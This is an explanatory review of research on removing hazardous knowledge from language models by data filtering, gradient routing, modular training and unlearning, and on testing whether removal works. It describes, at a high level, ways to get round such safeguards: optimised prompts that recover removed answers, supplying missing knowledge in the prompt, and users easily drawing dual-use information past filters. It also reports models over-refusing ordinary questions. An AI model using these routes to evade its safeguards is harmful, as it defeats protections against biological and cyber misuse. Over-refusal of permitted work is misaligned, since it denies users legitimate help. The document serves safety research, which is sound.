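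Researchers tried two ways of filtering medical tokens out of training. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In token removal, the model doesn't learn to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them so that the model never sees them.

To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford selected 600 features with medical descriptions from a sparse autoencoder trained on another model. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, as a precaution against split features and bad descriptions. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features at all, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the training data.

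The researchers measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. A model trained with token removal was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

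The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. In conversation, one of them said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and did not affect scores in other subjects.

Finer labels helped because medical knowledge also appears in non-medical documents, and a model can learn from very short passages. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A document filter would have to delete a lot of harmless text to catch every medical passage. The researchers varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter consistently did less damage to the model's ability in biology.

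### One unfamiliar subject

A developer might want a filtered model to refuse medical questions instead of inventing answers. Models trained with token removal learned this easily. After the same refusal training, they refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained with document filtering learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary questions too.

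Rathi and Radford think that the models only had to distinguish words they had been trained on from words they hadn't. That distinction doesn't help separate one area of medicine from another. A linear probe could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but it had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. It would therefore be hard for a developer to make a filtered model refuse questions about infectious disease but attempt those about neurology. Filtering had made medicine a single unfamiliar subject, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't allow fine control over several removed areas.

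To control pieces of knowledge separately, a developer would have to remove them separately, with labels for each. Otherwise, the developer has to keep the knowledge in the model and restrict its use. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), for example, trains a model to use hazardous knowledge only when the operator's software adds a special marker.

### Mistakes in the labels

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such mistakes matter, they flipped some of its labels at random. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

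A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes almost all the medicine but also a good deal of other text. Large models tolerate this better because they learn more biology from what is left. But the more the researchers removed, the worse the models became at everything. Aggressive filtering also suits a broad target better than a narrow one. A developer removing medicine can accept losing some borderline biology, but if the target is one use of aspirin, the borderline text contains most of what there is to know about the drug.

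Labelling was easier in one respect, because classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents could still label individual tokens. The filters built from them were only slightly less effective. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers also improved on the labels of a much weaker model.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would only find text that is about medicine, while the developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. These are mostly the same text for facts, but they may differ for skills such as the arithmetic that Ruis and colleagues studied. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a similar divide between scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and tendencies such as toxicity, which filtering has not durably suppressed.

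### Confining a subject to part of the model

Gradient routing is a training method that tolerates missing labels better. Normally, any training text can change any of the model's parameters. With gradient routing, the developer decides which texts can change which parts of the model, then after training deletes the part reserved for the unwanted subject.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the idea with the word "California". When the model learned to predict this word, they let training change only the parameters that feed one number in its representations. After training, that number was most closely associated with "California", followed by words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had not routed those words there. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a model specialises in a subject, related material tends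 to collect there even without a label.

Absorption helps a developer remove a whole subject after finding only some of the relevant text, but it could make it harder to remove knowledge about California while keeping knowledge about Oregon.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the forget set and divides the training data into three groups:

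- Text with a confident forget label changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text with a confident retain label passes through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The first test was to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much Spanish reached the rest of the model:

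leakage = Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model equally well ÷ unlabelled Spanish text in the training data.

In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were removed, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage, which is the ratio of the two amounts, was about 0.007. Under data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because any text the filter misses trains the model normally. SGTM's leakage stayed at or below 0.02 even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. The unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved parameters, which is consistent with absorption. SGTM made the model slightly worse at English than filtering did.

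### Removing biology from Wikipedia

English and Spanish share few words, so this was an easy case. In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's classification service had labeled as biology. A strict filter also removed articles labeled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment, because those articles often contain some biology.

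The strict filter removed more biology but did more damage to the related subjects, because it also removed the articles about them. The weak filter made the model worse at those subjects too, even though it kept all of their articles. A model evidently learns something about medicine, chemistry and the environment from biology articles, so even a perfect filter would cause this damage. By the standard of the retraining reference, a correct removal includes some loss of adjacent knowledge.

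SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and it damaged the related subjects more than one filter did and less than the other. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. All these comparisons use the model's error in predicting text, because models this small do too poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge for the results to be useful.

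The researchers then trained each model further on a mix of biology and other articles, until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost its biology knowledge.

| Method | What it removed | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Biology, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | Biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
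| SGTM | Parameters reserved for biology | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Relearning biology after filtering or SGTM took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as that, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. Relearning it after RMU took about a tenth as much as the original data contained.

Relearning took only 8% more training when three more fields were removed, so the strict filter did extra damage for little added durability. SGTM's small advantage over the weak filter may not be real either. Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early so that its general ability matched that of the SGTM model, and the two relearned biology similarly in the later stages.

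Filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but the margin varies from test to test. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

### A separate module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model with 800 million parameters separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run provides 16 combinations of subjects. With complete labels, switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and further training restored the subject about as slowly.

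The two approaches gave different results when the researchers removed half of the labels. They measured how far through training an ordinary model reaches the same prediction error on the removed subjects. The filtered model matched an ordinary one 85% of the way through training, because it had still learned the subjects from the unlabelled half of the text. With modules the figure was 60%, so the modular approach removed more of the knowledge but still left much of it.

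As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject. If that's right, experiments on small models understate what filtering can do.

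### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

All these methods require a developer to plan the removal before training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a way to remove knowledge after training so that it stays removed. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

Researchers used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it lacks some knowledge has really lost it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model could learn it. A new model that started with random parameters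 and was also trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The remaining knowledge of Korean must therefore have been in the bilingual model's parameters.

A developer can apply an ordinary unlearning method and then distill the result into a new model. The new model learns to copy the unlearned model's behavior, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that the unlearned model still has but no longer shows. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. It made relearning considerably slower with all three, and in some cases nearly as slow as after filtering the training data.

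Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

(1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise,

where α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the model starts afresh. At α = 0.6, each parameter shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The strongest setting matched the durability of filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

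In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove a skill instead of a language, taking multiplication and division out of models that had learned arithmetic while keeping addition and subtraction. The result of distillation depended on how well the unlearning method had first separated the two. One method, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the forget set, left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and distilling the RMU model made the removal less durable than distilling the other. A student copies its teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so distillation can make a removal last but can't be expected to make it more precise.

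### How narrow can the target be?

Most of these successes concern a language or a field of study, for which labels are fairly easy to get. Spanish looks different from English, Wikipedia sorts its articles by topic, and medical journals publish mostly medicine. There are no such labels for the use of aspirin against blood clots. A model might also infer this use from texts that never mention it but explain that aspirin stops blood platelets from sticking together, so a filter would have to deal with those too. Roland and colleagues concede that there may be no way to cleanly separate an unwanted capability from wanted ones when they overlap heavily.

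One of their smaller experiments shows how overlap between topics limits filtering even when the labels are perfect. They trained models on children's stories with certain topics left out. A model trained without the stories about deadlines could predict them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. Stories about deadlines use mostly the same words and plots as other stories, so the model could learn most of what it needed from the others. The models had only 26 million parameters, and larger ones might have shown a bigger difference.

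Other results suggest that narrower targets can work too. Removing medicine while keeping biology already requires a fairly fine distinction, because both subjects deal with cells, genes and proteins. Multiplication and addition are also closely related, and the better unlearning method removed one while keeping much of the other. In that case, though, the researchers could reliably label each problem by its operation.

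In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) varied the width of the filter for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The widest filter excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest excluded only those from viruses that infect humans. In one set of models, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Both filters excluded the group of proteins that accounted for most of the effect.

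The narrower filters mostly affected only the viral families they excluded, and even the widest hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. So a narrow target could be removed here with little effect on other knowledge. But the filters relied on labels that already existed, because biologists had sorted viruses into families and recorded which family each protein comes from. The removal was also less durable than O'Brien and colleagues' results might suggest. Further training on the excluded data restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, though the cost was higher for larger models.

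*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) reports the narrowest successful removals. It describes a billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia so that any one of about 6 million articles could later be removed. In each modified layer, 500 neurons are active for every article. Each article also activates a set of 100 neurons, chosen from a pool of 8,000 by a random process that depends on the article's title. Two articles share only one or two of these neurons on average.

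A fact that appears in only one article tends to be stored in that article's own neurons, because other articles interfere less with those neurons. Facts that many articles repeat are stored in the shared neurons. Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts found only in that article and preserved those that related articles also contained, much as retraining without the article did. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate.

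This is strong evidence that a small target can be easy to remove, but the target here is a document, not a piece of knowledge. The method performs what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. If a second article states the same fact, the model is supposed to keep that fact. A skill that draws on thousands of articles would survive the removal of any one of them. Removal requests also have to match the sources that the developer defined before training, and Ghosal and colleagues describe all other requests as an open problem.

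Some single facts may be easy to filter out because they have names. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that keyword filters remove specific facts and historical events more easily than abstract ideas or viewpoints. For example, a battle is a much narrower topic than medicine, but if it has a distinctive name, a list of words can find most of the text about it.

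Filtering therefore depends on whether someone can recognise the relevant text, and a target's size is only a rough guide to that. People can usually recognise text about a field of study, but they often can't pick out the text that supports a harmful use of ordinary knowledge, because the same passage can support a harmless use too.

### What developers filter

Filtering training data has become common among AI developers, but they reveal little about how broadly they do it. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, about filtering out harmful content. None of the statements gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how the result was checked. Rathi and Radford, who also include Google, describe the filtering at most leading companies as basic. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies remove whole areas such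 as virology or only a narrow selection of documents.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both exclusions are broad and follow categories that biologists had already defined.

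The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the model's developer in November 2026, describes automated filters for personal data and explicit content but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training.

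## Do capability tests show that a dangerous ability is gone?

A developer who has filtered hazardous material out of the training data, or trained a model to unlearn it, still has to check whether the removal worked, usually with an exam. Suppose the developer tried to remove Spanish. The model might still be able to say that *mesa* means table, or it might fail to produce that translation but pick it out of four options. It might translate a two-page letter, which also takes grammar and some idea of who is writing to whom. Or it might help someone who speaks no Spanish settle a dispute with a landlord in Madrid, which also depends on what that person asks, believes and does next.

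A model can have some of these abilities without the others. A vocabulary exam tests only whether a model knows and recognises a word, but a developer who removes hazardous knowledge mostly cares about what people can do with the model's help.

### Sampling facts and finding routes

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge is typically localised information, such as a fact. A capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, so it is spread more widely through the model's parameters.

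A test works well for a category of knowledge because the score on a random sample estimates how much of the category is left. If Spanish consisted of 1,000 words and the model still knew 100 of them, it would know about 20 of the words on a random test of 200. The tester could then estimate that a tenth of the vocabulary remained.

A test can miss a capability if the model has several ways to do the same thing. To explain a Spanish letter, for example, a model might use its own Spanish, guess from Portuguese and Italian, consult a dictionary pasted into the prompt, or run a translation program. If there are ten such methods and unlearning has blocked nine, a test of one method chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing the capability, yet the model can still explain the letter, perhaps more slowly.

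Testers also don't have a list of routes to sample from. A model that succeeds at a task has the capability, but a failure shows only that one approach didn't work with one amount of effort. Barez and colleagues therefore want tests to cover indirect ways of rebuilding a capability, combinations of the knowledge that remains, and deliberate attempts at recovery. They consider how to do this reliably an open problem.

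A model can retrieve even simple knowledge in more than one way, as with the fact about Paris in different languages. Qiu and colleagues report that unlearning in one language could reinforce harmful content in others, which a test in the first language would miss.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that current evaluations rely on proxies and don't verify that the internal representations are gone. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that these proxies can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is.

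Part of the problem is how answers are marked. A tester can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the text of each answer, averaged over the answer's length. Feng and colleagues briefly retrained several unlearned models and marked their answers to WMDP's biology questions both ways. The models tended to recover the original model's accuracy when marked by letter but often did not when marked by text, especially after negative preference optimisation (NPO).

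The researchers found a similar gap when they added an optimised prompt, 100 tokens that a search algorithm had chosen to bring out removed knowledge. The unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose among four lettered options, but only 26.3% when it wrote the answer itself. Feng and colleagues conclude that the higher score may overstate what the model knows. But partial knowledge could produce the same gap, because choosing an option takes less knowledge than writing an answer.

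The optimised prompt might also have supplied knowledge instead of revealing it. By the researchers' estimate, recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions with four options each takes

1,300 × log₂4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits,

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry

100 × log₂32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but it didn't necessarily contain them. The search had used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the rest.

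Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the exam questions until it overfitted to them, then used the overfitted model to optimise a prompt on seven questions. The prompt raised the original small model's score on the whole exam from 39.9% to 53.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

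Their experiment on invented people is harder to explain away. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU and gave them to Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU. Training the model on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions, which were supposed to concern different people. The model can't have remembered people it had never read about, so the questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like the return of removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger's control with invented birthdays guards against this mistake, but many relearning tests lack one.

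The answer format can change whether an unlearning method appears to work. Feng and colleagues compared an original model with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, using 100 questions from each WMDP subject. They measured how often a short optimised addition to the prompt could produce the right answer. Both methods lowered this success rate slightly when the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, and a lot when the right option had to be more likely than anything else the model might write. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

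Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report results in several formats side by side and disclose how much information a test could have given the model. Their experiments covered only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks. Still, the flaws they found affect tests of both categories and capabilities. A category is easier to sample, but the tester still needs questions that measure what they are meant to measure.

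### Questions that are harder to guess

Guessing is less likely to succeed on some newer benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how well models help with practical problems in virology laboratories. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the model must identify all the correct ones. A model marking statements at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024, compared with once in four on WMDP.

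On this test, a leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies the model as OpenAI's o3.

Strict marking, which gives credit for a question only if the model judges all six statements correctly, makes a high score stronger evidence that the model has the knowledge but a low score weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all six right only 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of the time. An unlearned model could therefore score badly while still knowing most of the material, so a developer checking a removal would also need to see how the model did on individual statements.

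Laboratory work also involves tasks that no quiz covers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI built it partly because existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. The benchmark comes closer than a quiz to testing a capability, but someone else still has to do the physical work.

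### From a good score to real help

An uplift study measures how much better people do with an AI model than without one. Zhang and colleagues ran one on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with 57 participants who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use several language models, while a control group had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

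Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. However, the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a more skilled user might get more help from the same model. This is another reason not to treat one group's failure as proof that an ability is absent.

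A larger trial found much less benefit in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model a dual-use virology workflow. Both groups could use the internet, and the models' safety classifiers were off. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

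| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily have been due to chance, but the group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with either modest help or no help.

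One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from experience and can't easily learn from text. Another is that the models often gave incorrect advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found by analysing the participants' conversations with them in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help a novice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on a would-be attacker's lack of laboratory experience.

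Hong and colleagues found that a model can do well on benchmarks without giving a novice much practical help. A developer who has removed dangerous knowledge from a model needs to know whether a low score means the model can't help. The trial can't show this, because it compared people using ordinary models with people using none, and nobody used a model that had knowledge removed.

A trial comparing an original model with an unlearned one could be too small to detect a successful removal. Suppose 77 people used each model, and four succeeded with the original and none with the unlearned one. If the models made no difference, all four successes would still fall in the original model's group about 6% of the time. The result would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even if the removal had prevented every success. Researchers could learn more by measuring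 partial progress and speed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, the group with language models grew cells successfully about six days earlier than the other group.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026 without the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions. The version closest to release scored higher than any previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks. It also did well at longer tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools. The model evidently had a lot of dual-use knowledge, so its protection against misuse depended on filters and other safeguards.

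Refusals can make a model look as though it lacks knowledge. In its pre-release results for another model, SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its benchmarks. On the questions they answered, both scored higher than the model being tested. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and answers 16 of the other 20 correctly, it scores 16% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if they are excluded. The 80% may be too high, since the questions it answered may have been easier, but the 16% is a poor measure of what the model knows.

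Cybersecurity results also depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity abilities as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, its system for managing risks from dangerous capabilities.

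If removing knowledge from Astra had reduced its ExploitGym score to zero, the model might still have done well on ExploitBench. A perfect score also can't show how much ability a model could lose before it began to fail, and that amount may differ greatly between two models that both score 100%.

### Harmful abilities from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues argue that some harmful abilities would survive even if every hazardous fact were removed, because a model can assemble them from harmless knowledge. They consider the influence of particular training examples relatively easy to remove. General knowledge spread over many examples is harder, and knowledge whose safety depends on context is harder still. They consider abilities hardest to remove when they combine basic skills, such as understanding language and reasoning, and nobody can trace them to particular examples.

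This leaves developers with no obvious forget set. Barez and colleagues expect developers will have to revise the target repeatedly as they discover new ways a capability can appear. Each revision may remove more useful knowledge, so a target that began as one narrow ability could end up covering much of a field.

Their paper is a review with no new experiments, and the argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. A model can't deduce the year of an obscure battle from general knowledge of history, and some practical work depends on similarly arbitrary facts. But a model may be able to work out aspirin's use against clots, much as it could deduce the family relationships in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Models should be able to derive more as their reasoning improves.

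Protein design is a recent example of specialist work done with general reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. Researchers usually use specialised biology models for this work. Laboratory tests produced evidence of binding across five targets for proteins based on the designs.

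According to excerpts from the announcement in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news report, an internal research model matched or outperformed specialised models on many design tasks. The models' written reasoning suggests they draw on mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology.

However, specialised models helped GPT-6 supply sequences and choose candidates for the laboratory tests. OpenAI also did not test removing knowledge from the model, so the result can't show whether a model trained without any protein biology could design proteins. GPT-6 may rely on a good deal of specialist knowledge from its training.

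More than one model can have the same ability. Filtering out viral proteins weakened Maiwald and colleagues' specialised models, but a person might still get similar work from a general model that reasons its way to a design. A general model might also operate a specialised one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that language-model agents can increasingly carry out some biological design workflows on their own. An agent that has lost some knowledge of biology might therefore still reach the same result by using a tool that has it.

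### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

Someone can also give a model the knowledge it lacks. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning" and illustrate it with animals. Suppose a model knows these definitions:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model but leaves the concepts of cats, size and stripes. A user can define a tiger in the prompt, under that name or another, and the model can then reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" as well, and the model would also lose the concept of a zebra.

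In symbols, if M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one, x a question about the removed topic and p the text that the user adds, then

M(x) ≈ M′(p + x).

A better unlearning method can't fix this, because even a model trained without any data about tigers, the best possible result of removal, can learn about them from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same effect in their filtered models, which answered questions well when given the relevant abstracts.

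Anyone who can explain what a tiger is doesn't need the model to tell them, which limits the problem for isolated facts. But a user may have a document they can't understand or apply, and the model's reasoning would then still help. An agent with web access may also find the document itself, so the user needs to know even less. Shumailov and colleagues count anything a model can retrieve as part of its available knowledge, so an exam without web access tests only part of the knowledge available to an agent.

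They conclude that developers also need filters to stop people from reintroducing the removed knowledge. These filters have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and a harmful task might consist of several requests that each look harmless.

### One safeguard among several

Defenders of removal can reply that it is useful even if it only makes misuse harder. If attackers have to find missing documents, retrain the model or consult an expert, some will give up and others will take longer or make mistakes. Barez and colleagues don't reject this role for unlearning, which they call one component of a broader safety framework, but they consider it more promising for removing data than for controlling capabilities.

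Safeguards outside the model may matter more against some attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, restricting information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other countries would have to deter. Removing knowledge from a model is one way to restrict information, so on this view it would do little against a state.

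Combining safeguards helps less when the same people can get past all of them. Suppose removal stops 70% of attempts and a filter also stops 70%. If the two work independently, 9% of attempts get through (0.3 × 0.3). But if everyone who gets past removal by supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt can also evade the filter, 30% get through, so the filter adds nothing.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in the code it writes. It might also be worse at noticing that a request is dangerous. A filter outside the model could still detect such requests, but it would need some of the knowledge the developer removed from the model.

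If the aim is to make a dangerous ability harder to recover or use, a test should measure how much harder it has become. Relearning experiments do this when they measure how much text and computation it takes to restore a model's knowledge of a subject. Uplift trials could do it by comparing how long people take, or how far they get, with different models. These measurements would be more useful than a finding that an ability is present or absent, but they would go out of date as models, tools and users improved.

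### Keeping the knowledge for approved users

A developer can instead leave dual-use knowledge in the model and restrict who may use it. Barez and colleagues think such knowledge calls for sophisticated access controls, because the vulnerability details a security professional needs could be dangerous in other hands. Access controls can take the user into account, which a change to the model's knowledge can't do by itself.

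OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol by first releasing it only to a limited set of trusted organisations. The modules Roland and colleagues trained would allow finer control, since an operator could switch on virology for one customer and leave it off for another. Li and colleagues suggest separate models for the public and for approved users, which would combine access control with removal.

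Access controls can fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards. The models date from 2025 and the figure is self-reported, but it shows that safeguards can do little to hinder the people they are meant to stop. Approved users can also misuse what they get, or lose control of their accounts.

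These controls work only while the developer runs the model. Once people can download its parameters, they can run it without the developer's filters or identity checks, so any protection has to be in the parameters. Removal therefore matters most for downloadable models, whose users can also retrain them, connect them to tools and put whatever they like in the prompt.
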